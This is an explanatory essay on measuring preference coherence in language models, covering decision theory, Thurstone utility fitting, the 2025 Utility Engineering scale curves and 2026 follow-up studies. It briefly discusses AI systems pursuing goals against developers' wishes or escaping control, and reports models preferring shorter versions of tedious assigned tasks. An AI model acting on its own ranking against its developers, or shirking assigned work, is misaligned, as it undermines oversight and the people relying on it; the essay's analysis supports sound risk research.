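# What rising preference coherence in language models says about the risk from stronger ones

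## Preferences, utility functions and the forecasting question

When asked which of two events it would rather see happen, a large language model will usually pick one. Preference coherence is the degree to which its answers to a few thousand such questions fit together rather than contradict each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that preference coherence is higher in larger models. Forecasters have to judge how much this trend in questionnaire answers should raise their estimates of the danger from systems that nobody has built yet.

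The vocabulary for answering it comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, wishes and choices ought to hang together.

### Three holidays

A preference is somebody's comparison of two things by their value: the agent prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates this from the judgment that X is good, which looks at one thing only, and from the claim that X is better than Y whoever is asking. For an example, take the three holiday destinations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015): Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. (She is an unusual traveller, but the ranking is the encyclopedia's.)

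Her preferences are complete if, for any two destinations, she either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning she ranks them as equals. Indifference is different from having no view. If she ranked Bangkok and Cardiff equally, a free breakfast in Cardiff would make her prefer Cardiff. If she can't compare a tropical city with a Welsh one, her preferences are incomplete, and she may still have no preference after the breakfast is added.

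A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. People do break this rule, and not always from carelessness. She might prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam for the weather, Cardiff to Bangkok for the shorter flight, and Amsterdam to Cardiff for the museums. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they form a cycle.

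A traveller might prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she has a ticket to Amsterdam, she will swap it for one to Bangkok, and then swap that for one to Cardiff. She will then hand over the Cardiff ticket and pay ten dollars to get the Amsterdam ticket back. She now has the ticket she started with and ten dollars less, and the ticket seller can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences should be transitive.

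If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, each option can be given a number so that preferred options have higher numbers and equally preferred options have the same number. This assignment is called a utility function. "Utility" once meant a quantity of pleasure, but a modern utility function records only a ranking, so any numbers in the same order work. For someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 10.

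That looseness becomes a problem once chance is involved. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are numbered 0, 1 and 2, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 1, the same as a certain trip to Bangkok. If they are numbered 0, 1 and 10, the toss averages 5 and is much better than Bangkok. To settle on the right numbers, someone has to ask the traveller about gambles. Suppose Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and she finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. Bangkok then gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If a 1/10 chance of Cardiff had been enough, Bangkok would get only 0.1, barely better than Amsterdam.

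The sum in that calculation, of each prize's utility times its probability, is the lottery's expected utility. An agent has the expected utility property if the value it puts on a lottery always equals this sum. This property can be tested. For example, a traveller who gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4 should choose it over the coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, which is worth 1/2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that agents choose as if they maximized expected utility if their preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that for any prize ranked between two others, the agent is indifferent between that prize and some lottery over the other two. Independence means that giving two lotteries the same extra chance of the same third prize never reverses the agent's preference between them.

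Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. In practice no model passes or fails this test outright, so researchers measure degrees of coherence, using several measures that may disagree. A claim that coherence is rising therefore means little unless we know which measure rose.

### How researchers ask a model

The standard way to measure a model's preferences is the forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two options and doesn't allow "neither" or "equal". Mazeika and colleagues present two short descriptions labelled A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tell the model to reply with only the letter. The descriptions vary widely in importance and include receiving a pet parrot, a ten percent fall in global poverty, and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

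As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if preference just means a disposition to choose, and a choice has to be made, preferences are automatically complete. A model forced to choose will name a letter even if it has a gap in its preferences. So researchers have to look for completeness indirectly, for instance by asking the same question many times and measuring how lopsided the answers are.

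Asking the same question many times makes sense because a language model's reply normally varies. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in most of their experiments. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a later study that uses their set-up, instead reads the model's probabilities for the two answers directly.

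Many models also show position bias, which means they favour the first option, or the letter A, regardless of what it stands for. The remedy is to ask every question in both orders and pool the answers. Suppose a model picks the parrot ten times out of ten when the parrot is option A, and four times out of ten when it is option B. The pooled rate is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. A model that always answers "A" would pick the parrot 10 times out of 20, the rate expected from random choice.

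Mazeika and colleagues interpret that last pattern as a model's way of expressing indifference when the format allows no other. A model that did not understand the two descriptions could also produce it, and the pooled rate would be 0.5 in either case.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, guard against more of these accidents. They present every pair of options in four wordings and both orders, which makes eight conditions, and they give the options random names instead of A and B. By "preference" they mean only that a model's behaviour looks as if some ranking had produced it, and they make no claim about what happens inside the model. That definition is the safe one to start from, because whether such behaviour reflects a real goal is part of what is in dispute.

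A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and collecting ten answers for each pair in each order would take almost 2.5 million answers. That is too many to be practical, so researchers choose pairs as they go along, favouring outcomes that look close in value and have seldom come up. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses 12,500 comparisons on a list of 500, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

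### From choices to a utility model

The answers now form a table of rates, showing, for example, that one outcome was chosen over another 70 percent of the time. An ordinary utility function can't produce such a table, because the option with the higher utility would always win. The usual solution is a model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced this kind of measurement in 1927. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome x has a mean μx, its typical utility, and a variance σx², which measures how much that utility varies from one asking to the next. For each question comparing x and y, the model independently draws one value from each curve, and the outcome with the higher value wins.

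The difference between two independent bell-curve draws follows a bell curve too, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins whenever the difference is above zero, and so

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below z.

If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the variances sum to 1, the square root of 1 is 1, and the probability of choosing x is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If x is Cardiff and y is Bangkok, a traveller with these numbers picks Cardiff about 84 times out of 100. With equal means, the probability is 0.5 whatever the variances. If the difference in means stays at 1 but each variance grows to 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, because the utilities vary more around the same average gap.

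Fitting the model involves finding the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable. The result is a utility model, a set of numbers that predicts which outcome will win each comparison. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* simplifies the model by fixing every variance at 1, so that when two means differ by 1, the outcome with the higher mean has a probability of about 0.76 of winning.

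A utility model can be fitted to any table of choices, even the results of coin tosses, so the existence of one doesn't show that preferences are coherent. The relevant measure is held-out accuracy, the share of choices left out of the fitting that the utility model predicts correctly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which uses the same framework, applies a held-out accuracy threshold of 0.85 as a sanity check before any further testing.

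High held-out accuracy is evidence of coherence because the formula can't predict majority choices that form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. It predicts that outcome x beats y more than half the time exactly when μx is greater than μy, and the means are ordinary numbers, which can't be ordered in a cycle. The formula will therefore fit poorly if a model's real choices contain many cycles.

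Equal variances tighten the constraint further. If x beats y 76 percent of the time and y beats z 76 percent of the time, then x has to beat z about 92 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues use a looser rule, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate for x over z to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. If the observed rate for x over z were 60 percent, no single ranking with the same amount of random variation on every outcome could account for the choices.

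### Why anyone connects coherence with danger

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the risk from an AI system depends on its propensities (its goals and values) as well as its capabilities. A system that ranks states of the world the same way however it is asked has something it could pursue, even against its developers' wishes if their ranking differs, whereas a system whose answers flip with the order of the options has no consistent ranking to pursue. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* concludes that more advanced models may show stronger forms of goal-directed behaviour. However, a coherent ranking need not conflict with what developers want, since a perfectly coherent system might put obedience at the top. Theorists also still dispute whether money-pump and related arguments show that capable systems must come to pursue goals at all.

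### Five inferences between the trend and a forecast

A forecaster who hears about the trend already has some probability in mind for, say, a future system escaping its developers' control. For the trend to raise that probability by much, five things have to be true:

1. Coherence really does rise with scale.
2. What rises is the coherence of preferences.
3. The rise will continue in systems stronger than any that researchers have measured.
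4. The preferences that a model states when asked also steer what it does.
5. Systems that act on coherent preferences are more dangerous than systems that don't.

Whether coherence rises with scale may depend on what "scale" means. It can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a benchmark score or the release date, and coherence may rise with one of these but not another. The models also come from a handful of developers, and those from the same developer share data and methods, so twenty of them provide less evidence than twenty independent observations. A stricter measure of coherence could also show a different trend, or none.

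Even a solid trend might not be about preferences. Chawla and colleagues use their forced-choice procedure to ask which of two American cities has the larger population. A model that answered those questions with perfect consistency would fit a utility model well, but this would show only that it knows geography. Better reading comprehension could similarly raise consistency on questions about states of the world. A weak model that misreads half the descriptions will answer inconsistently whatever its preferences, and a stronger model will answer more consistently because it reads them better.

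Coherence scores can't keep rising indefinitely because they are capped at 100 percent. When they level off, it may be hard to tell whether the models have stopped changing or the measure can no longer detect the change. Developers also change how they train models, so a curve from one generation of methods is an unreliable guide to the next.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what they do. The traveller may say in a survey that she prefers Cardiff and then book a trip to Bangkok. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences, but a forecast of danger is about what systems do when they have tools, money and time.

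The last claim needs checking. Developers can at least inspect a system with a stable ranking and try to correct it, while an erratic system can do plenty of damage without pursuing any particular goal. Either could be more dangerous, depending on what the ranking contains.

If any one of these five claims is false, the forecaster should update less. Even mild doubts add up, since someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about 33 percent. How much less to update depends on which claim fails. Some of the worry would remain if coherence stopped rising tomorrow, because today's models would keep whatever coherence they already have, but almost none would remain if stated preferences never influenced behaviour.

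## The scale curves reported in 2025

The claim that preference coherence rises with scale rests on a set of charts in *Utility Engineering*, a preprint from February 2025. Each chart has one dot per model, with general ability on the horizontal axis and a measure of coherence on the vertical axis. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these charts that language models "do indeed form coherent value systems that grow stronger with model scale", and they took this to suggest that "genuine internal utilities" were emerging.

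Mazeika and colleagues removed the word "genuine" from the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They also added a claim to have established for the first time that language models have meaningful values in the decision-theoretic sense, so the published version hardly weakens the paper's position.

### The design

Mazeika and colleagues used a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked a model about each selected pair ten times in each order and pooled the twenty answers. They left the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, at its usual value of 1.

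A program chose the pairs by active learning, using the results so far to pick the next ones. It fitted a first utility model to 500 random pairs, in which every outcome appeared twice. It then added pairs in batches of 500, favouring those with close utilities, and refitted the utility model after each batch. It used 8,965 pairs per language model, about 7 percent of all possible pairs. The pairs held out for testing were chosen at random, which makes the test easier than the training. A random pair may well contain outcomes with very different utilities, such as the asteroid and the kayak.

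"Scale" on these charts means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The models score from roughly 50 to 90 percent. Bigger models usually score higher, but not always. In the paper's ordering, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters comes below a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion. Strictly speaking, the charts show coherence rising with exam scores.

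The number of models tested is unclear. The main text gives 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, 23 in total. The appendix lists 33, of which 28 are open, as the models for "most experiments", and a chart comparing models' utilities has 21. The NeurIPS version repeats the counts of 23 and 33 without reconciling them, and its other headline figures are also unchanged. Its new numbers are mainly the count of pairs and the scores of a simulated model that answers by coin flip, which make the curves easier to interpret.

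Mazeika and colleagues summarize each chart with a correlation, a number that is 1 if the dots lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between models that a straight-line relationship with MMLU score accounts for.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | Share of variation |
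|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.87 | 76% |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.79 | 62% |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.76 | 57% |
| Error on lotteries with stated odds | −0.87 | 76% |
| Error on lotteries with unstated odds | −0.68 | 46% |
| Error in valuing means by their ends | −0.56 | 31% |
| Utility maximization score | 0.87 | 76% |

In all seven correlations, higher-scoring models tend to be more coherent. The correlations differ a good deal in strength, and even more in what we can infer from them.

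### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Decisiveness measures how lopsided a model's answers are. It is the share of the twenty answers to each pair that went to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, scores 90.3 percent. A simulated coin-flipper scores 58.7 percent, rather than 50, because twenty tosses rarely split evenly and the majority side gets 58.8 percent on average. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50 percent, below the coin-flipper, because the two orders of each pair cancel out. Part of the rise in decisiveness may therefore come from position bias fading in larger models, whether that bias expresses indifference or confusion.

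Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but they concede that a decisive model's preferences could still be arranged at random. So they also repeatedly drew three outcomes at random and counted how often the model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If a model chose between outcomes by coin flip, its preferences among any three would form a cycle 25 percent of the time. Three outcomes make three comparisons, each with two possible winners, so there are eight equally likely patterns, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle falls below 1 percent in the largest models. But their value for GPT-4o, which comes last in their ordering by MMLU score, is about 2.5 percent, so "below 1 percent" can't be true of all the highest-scoring models. Their simulation of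 random choices also gives about 33 percent rather than the expected 25. Their treatment of ties might explain this, but the appendix they cite for the calculation covers the study's limitations instead.

Neither discrepancy threatens the basic result, since 2.5 percent is a tenth of the chance rate. The harder question is why cycles become rarer. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking x over y over z, but on any given pair it has a probability e of giving the wrong majority answer. Its choices form a circle if it gets only the x–z comparison wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e, or if it gets only that comparison right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The two add up to

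P(cycle) = e(1 − e).

At e = 0.5 this is the familiar 25 percent, at e = 0.1 it is 9 percent, and at e = 0.01 it is about 1 percent. A series of models could thus go from 9 percent to 1 percent with the same underlying ranking, just by slipping less often. Fewer slips would also raise decisiveness and make choices easier to predict. Since a drop in noise could move all three curves, they should not count as three separate discoveries.

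GPT-4o scores 92.0 percent on held-out accuracy, and the coin-flipper scores 50.3 percent. The gap is much too wide to be luck, and it is the most direct evidence that a single ranking underlies a model's answers. The utility model still gets roughly one random pair in twelve wrong. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because nothing can reliably predict the majority answer when a model is evenly split.

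None of the three measures depends on what the ranking is about. Imagine a model that always picks whichever description comes first in alphabetical order. It would be perfectly decisive, it would have no cycles, and a utility model would predict its choices almost perfectly. Nobody would say that it had values. Real models clearly aren't doing this, but the example shows how much work the other measures have to do. (The method also produces a ranking for a model told to answer as Joe Biden, so even a sensible ranking need not be the model's own.)

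### Looking for utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the ranking in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They gave a language model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict the mean and variance that the utility model had assigned to that outcome. They then checked how well the probe's predictions accounted for the language model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

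The probe did little better than chance in the smallest models. Its accuracy rose with size across three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in the largest it came close to the utility model's accuracy. In a separate comparison of two Qwen and two Llama models, errors were lower in the larger models and in later layers.

This result goes beyond the questionnaire because the probe worked from one outcome at a time. The model's representation of the kayak or the asteroid alone contained enough information to place that outcome in the ranking. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose. A model that understands text well will represent how good or bad an event sounds to people, and a probe could detect that even if the model had no preferences. Three models from one developer are also weak evidence of a trend.

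### Lotteries and means to an end

Tests on lotteries are more demanding, because an alphabetical chooser would do badly on them. The more consistently one outcome beats another, the further apart the utility model places them, but this spacing may not predict choices about gambles. For example, if Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, and the language model's choices put a coin toss between them at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the error is 0.2.

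Mazeika and colleagues averaged the size of this error over many lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. On their chart, the average falls from around 1.0 in weak models to around 0.3 in strong ones, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. The expected utility property holds better in stronger models, but still only approximately. The correlation of −0.87 is among the three strongest of the seven. Arithmetic could partly explain it, since a model that multiplies 0.5 by $100 can rate the lottery about the same as a gift of $50.

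To guard against this, Mazeika and colleagues ran a version with no stated odds, so the model had to supply them itself. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match the average utility of the individual Democrats who might win, weighted by their chances. The error again shrinks as MMLU rises, but the correlation is weaker, at −0.68. They infer that larger models incorporate their beliefs about the world into their valuations. That may be right, but some of these lotteries could be easy to pass. If a model likes all the plausible Democrats about equally, any weighted average of their utilities will be nearly the same, whatever odds the model assigns. The test is therefore informative only where the possible results differ widely in value.

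The remaining structural test concerns instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 miniature stories, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't bother. If he works hard, he has a 70 percent chance of promotion and a 30 percent chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. If promotion has a value of 1 and burnout a value of 0, working hard is worth 0.7 and not bothering is worth 0.2, purely for what they lead to. For each story, the researchers searched for the two ending values that best reproduced the model's utilities for both starting points and both endings. The instrumentality loss is the remaining mismatch.

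The loss falls as MMLU score rises, but this is the weakest of the seven relationships. The correlation is −0.56. With 23 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to −0.79, but models that share developers and data are not independent. As a control, Mazeika and colleagues used unrealistic odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The loss was then much higher and no longer fell as MMLU score rose (correlation 0.13).

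They take the control as further evidence that models value some things as means. But a model could approve of both hard work and promotions without connecting the two. Its utilities would still fit the realistic story, where an action it approves of usually leads to an outcome it approves of, and would clash with the reversed one. This is plausible, because people often write approvingly of both diligence and promotion. To separate the two explanations, one would have to give a model an unfamiliar action that it has no other reason to approve or disapprove of, change what the action leads to, and see whether the action's utility changed accordingly.

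### What the utility maximization score measures

The utility maximization score is the share of open-ended questions on which a model picks the option with the highest utility according to its earlier forced choices. For example, Mazeika and colleagues asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The model answered in its own words, and the researchers checked whether the painting it named was the one with the highest utility. The score passes 60 percent in the largest models.

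The score measures agreement between two ways of asking for a preference, so a model could pass by naming the same famous painting in both formats. The score is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of options per question. Random answers would match 20 percent of the time with five options and 50 percent with two. The rise with MMLU score is still informative if every model faced the same questions.

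One side experiment is weak evidence of a closer link between forced choices and open answers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B so that its forced choices matched the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with those votes rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its utility maximization score fell by nearly a fifth, from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. They describe the score as mostly preserved, which would mean that the open answers had shifted along with the new utilities. However, this was one small model, and the score would also have held up if the retraining had barely changed how the model ranks things like paintings.

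As soon as people began discussing the paper in online forums, critics objected to the term "utility maximization". They argued that Mazeika and colleagues had shown self-consistency, meaning that models give compatible answers to simple questions. An agent that maximizes utility must also act on those answers. The critics wanted to see models behave as a single utility function would predict, in varied settings where their actions had at least slightly real consequences. Ideally, it would be the function fitted to the models' questionnaire answers. They added that people's stated and revealed preferences often differ, and that there was no reason to assume a model's would match.

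A defender of the paper replied that a language model acts by producing text, so the only way to make it an agent is to ask it what it would do, as the open-ended questions did. The defender also thought 60 percent was impressive, since few living creatures would name their best option that often without stopping to think. The critics answered that a model that says which painting it would save is still reporting a preference, and that a proper test would look at its everyday replies to users or at what it does when it has tools.

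The critics have the stronger argument. Everything a language model does consists of text, but text that runs a command or sends an email differs from text that only answers a survey. Naming a painting also involves no planning, whereas the worry about maximizers is that they will find and carry out effective ways to get whatever they rank highest. The defender has a point about definitions. The discussion had no agreed test for a utility maximizer, and if the term covers anything whose choices mostly fit a utility function, then the paper's evidence is enough. The score supports only that weak sense, which gives a forecaster much less to worry about than the strong sense would.

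### Checks on two models

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they had fitted depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the capitalization and spacing, reworded the request, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions inside long logs of software engineering work. After each change they refitted the utilities, which remained highly correlated with the originals. Changing the temperature made almost no difference (correlations above 0.99), while changing the number of answers per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

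These are sensible checks, and they make it unlikely that GPT-4o's ranking is an accident of one prompt. But the researchers ran them only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from one company that have the highest and sixth-highest MMLU scores of the paper's 21 models. Stable results for strong models don't show that the curve's slope is stable, because the slope depends just as much on the weak models. If the weak models had trouble with this particular wording, a simpler wording might raise their coherence and flatten the curve.

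The limitations appendix in the NeurIPS version describes another difficulty for comparing models. Each outcome is a piece of news, and how good the news is depends on what the model already believes. A model that thought cancer had been cured years ago would see little value in hearing that it had been cured. Mazeika and colleagues say they found little distortion from this in practice, but that fixing a common starting point could strengthen the conclusions. The trend needs a similar check, in which all 33 models answer the same questions in several wordings, with the background facts spelled out, to see whether the slope stays the same.

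## Whether newer models continue the curve or flatten it

If the trend in the 2025 charts is real, the much stronger models released since then should be more coherent. The cleanest check would be to give each new model the same 500 outcomes and score its answers the same way. Three studies from the summer of 2026 come close, but they used different questions, so they are better evidence about the trend's direction than about its slope.

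### Choices that the model has to carry out

The broadest of the three, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models from 10 providers and made each model do whatever it chose. In one experiment, the models read two questions in the style of the question-and-answer website Quora, wrote A or B on the first line, and then answered the question they had picked. In another, they chose between two jobs from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, and had to start work on the one they picked. Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, but did not tell the models this before they chose.

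The 200 questions came in 20 groups of ten, and the models compared only questions from the same group. Each group contains 120 triples, for a total of 2,400. The cycle probability is the share of these triples in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To measure preference strength, Wang and colleagues fitted a model closely related to Thurstone's and averaged how far its predicted choice rates lie from 50 percent. A predicted 80-20 split contributes 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5.

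They measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Cycles became rarer as the index rose (r = −0.67), and preferences became stronger, both on questions (r = 0.51) and on work tasks (r = 0.55). They repeated the calculation with other measures of capability, three of which are in the table: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines several dozen benchmarks; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and the model's release date.

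| Measure | Intelligence Index | ECI | GPQA Diamond | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle probability (logarithm), questions | −0.67 | −0.79 | −0.82 | −0.69 |
| Preference strength, questions | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Preference strength, work tasks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Number of models | 20 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

The direction is the same in every column. That is a little less reassuring than it looks, because these measures mostly agree about which models are strong. Cycles on work tasks also become rarer with capability, but that correlation shrinks to −0.25, which could easily be chance, when Wang and colleagues leave out the models with strong position bias. (On questions it only weakens to −0.60.)

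So the forecast was right about the direction, even with new questions, new models and a different team. The slope is harder to judge. The 2025 correlation for cycles was −0.79. With 20 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval around the newer correlation of −0.67 would run from about −0.32 to −0.86, so the two results are compatible. Preference strength has a weaker correlation than the 0.87 for decisiveness, its nearest equivalent in 2025. Part of the difference may be that position bias lowers decisiveness as Mazeika and colleagues measure it, whereas Wang and colleagues remove that bias before they compute strength.

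A correlation over the whole sample can't show whether coherence is still rising among the most capable models. Nine of the 20 models score 27 or less on the Intelligence Index, and the other eleven score 37 or more. If every model in the lower group had a cycle probability of 5 percent and every model in the upper group had 1 percent, coherence would have stopped rising at an index score of around 30, yet the correlation would be −0.91, stronger than the real one. Checking whether coherence is still rising among the best models would require analyzing the upper eleven alone. This is possible because Wang and colleagues have published the models' responses, but with eleven models a correlation has to be larger than about 0.6 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance.

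In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues offered each model two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and some were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Most models chose the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of the same length, and this gap was wider in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before they answer and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

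A model that picks at random shows no gap, so the gap could widen simply because newer models choose less randomly, even if they dislike tedium no more than older ones did. But that doesn't explain why the models avoid tedious work rather than favor it. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain this either, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

### Measures near their limit

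Other recent results look almost flat. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports held-out accuracy for seven models on four lists. Three lists concern lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth covers political policies. The average over all models and lists is 0.944. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scores 0.936, slightly above the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.934. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, scores 0.956.

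The type of question affects accuracy about three times as much as the model does. Average accuracy is 0.921 on policies and 0.986 on religions. Each outcome on the religion list combines a faith with a number of people, from one to a thousand, and the models almost always prefer saving more people of a given faith. A utility model can predict most of these pairs correctly by learning to favor the larger number. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation that makes answers hard to predict.

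Each model's average is based on about 2,300 held-out pairs, which gives a sampling error of roughly half a percentage point. Most of the differences between the seven models are therefore too small to interpret.

The Qwen score doesn't show that capability is irrelevant, though, because small models have improved a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scores 37 on the Intelligence Index, while an older Llama model with 70 billion scores 14. A 9-billion-parameter model from 2026 may be strong by 2024 standards, in which case its high coherence score fits the trend.

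In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Among the triples in which a model prefers A to B and B to C, their transitivity score is the share in which it also prefers A to C. Choosing at random would score 0.5. They report a range of 0.957 to 1.000 in their text, but their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.

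Four models have a perfect score, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which both date from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' sample, scores 0.994, about what one failure in 180 triples would produce. A model that weak already has almost no room to improve, so the test can't detect improvement in stronger ones. The one low score belongs to Haiku, which is newer than either GPT-4o model, so the scores don't rise smoothly over time. All twelve models score 1.000 on two further tests: choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and passing through a point of indifference as one portfolio gradually improves.

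### What a flat stretch can hide

Scores near 100 percent have to level off whether or not the thing behind them is still growing. This is the ceiling effect.

In Thurstone's formula, the choice rate depends only on d, the gap between two mean utilities divided by the size of the random variation in that gap. The rate can level off while d keeps growing. If d is 0.5 in one generation of models and doubles in each of the next three, to 1, 2 and 4, the choice rate rises from 69 percent to 84, then 98, then just under 100. The gains are 15, 14 and 2 points, even though d grows by more each time. A later rise in d from 4 to 40 would barely change the choice rate.

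The hidden growth could still matter in practice. Suppose a different wording, or a contrary instruction, shifts d by 2 in favour of the less preferred outcome. A model with d = 2 would then choose each outcome half the time, while a model with d = 4 would still choose the preferred one 98 percent of the time, even though the two models looked almost the same on the original questionnaire. But a flat curve near the ceiling isn't evidence that d is growing, because the curve would also be flat if d had stopped.

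Wang et al. and Mazeika et al. both take the logarithm of cycle probability, which spreads out the low values where scores crowd together. A fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent then counts as much as a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. This helps only when there are enough cycles to count. Out of 2,400 triples, 1 percent is 24 cycles and 0.1 percent is two or three, and below that a model's score is mostly luck.

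Scores on the horizontal axis can reach a ceiling too. Wang and colleagues dropped MMLU, the exam used in the 2025 charts, because many of their models already score near its maximum. Models of very different ability then get nearly the same score and bunch together at the right edge of the chart, where any difference in coherence between them makes the curve look steeper than it is.

### A straight line and two S-curves

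Even when a score has plenty of room left, the measured points may not settle where it is going. Take an invented score that stood at 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent at four equally spaced levels of capability. (The last figure is realistic, since the utility maximization score passed 60 percent in the largest models of 2025.) A straight line fits these points perfectly. An S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, fits them almost as well, even if its limit is only 70 percent:

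score = 70 / (1 + e^(−0.65(t − 0.45))),

where t is the number of capability steps since the first measurement. An S-curve with a limit of 100 percent fits better still.

| Step | Measured | Straight line | S-curve, limit 100 | S-curve, limit 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| 4 | – | 70 | 69 | 64 |
| 5 | – | 80 | 77 | 67 |
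| 6 | – | 90 | 84 | 68 |
| 7 | – | 100 | 89 | 69 |

Over the measured steps, the three curves differ by less than two percentage points, and real models scatter around their trend by more than that. Four steps later, the straight line reaches 100 percent, while one of the S-curves never passes 70. The straight line has to be wrong eventually, because its next value would be 110 percent, but ruling it out doesn't help anyone choose between the two S-curves.

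A test can have a limit of 70 percent even for a model that is as consistent as possible. Suppose a model likes two options equally on 60 percent of the open-ended questions and has a clear favourite on the rest. Its free answer will match its top-rated option every time on the clear questions and half the time on the others, for a score of 40 + 30 = 70 percent. This limit comes from the questions, so anyone extrapolating the utility maximization score should first find out how many of its questions are near-ties.

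New measurements would quickly show which curve fits better. The line and the lower S-curve differ by 6 points one step beyond the data and by 13 points after two steps. But the new measurements have to come from the same test, since switching to easier or harder questions could change the score by more than these gaps.

### Where there is still room

Two of the 2025 measures, the utility maximization score and the error on lotteries, still had plenty of room to improve, but none of the three 2026 studies repeated them. They went back to cycles, strength of preference and held-out accuracy, which are easier to collect. Except for strength of preference, these measures are mostly close to their limits.

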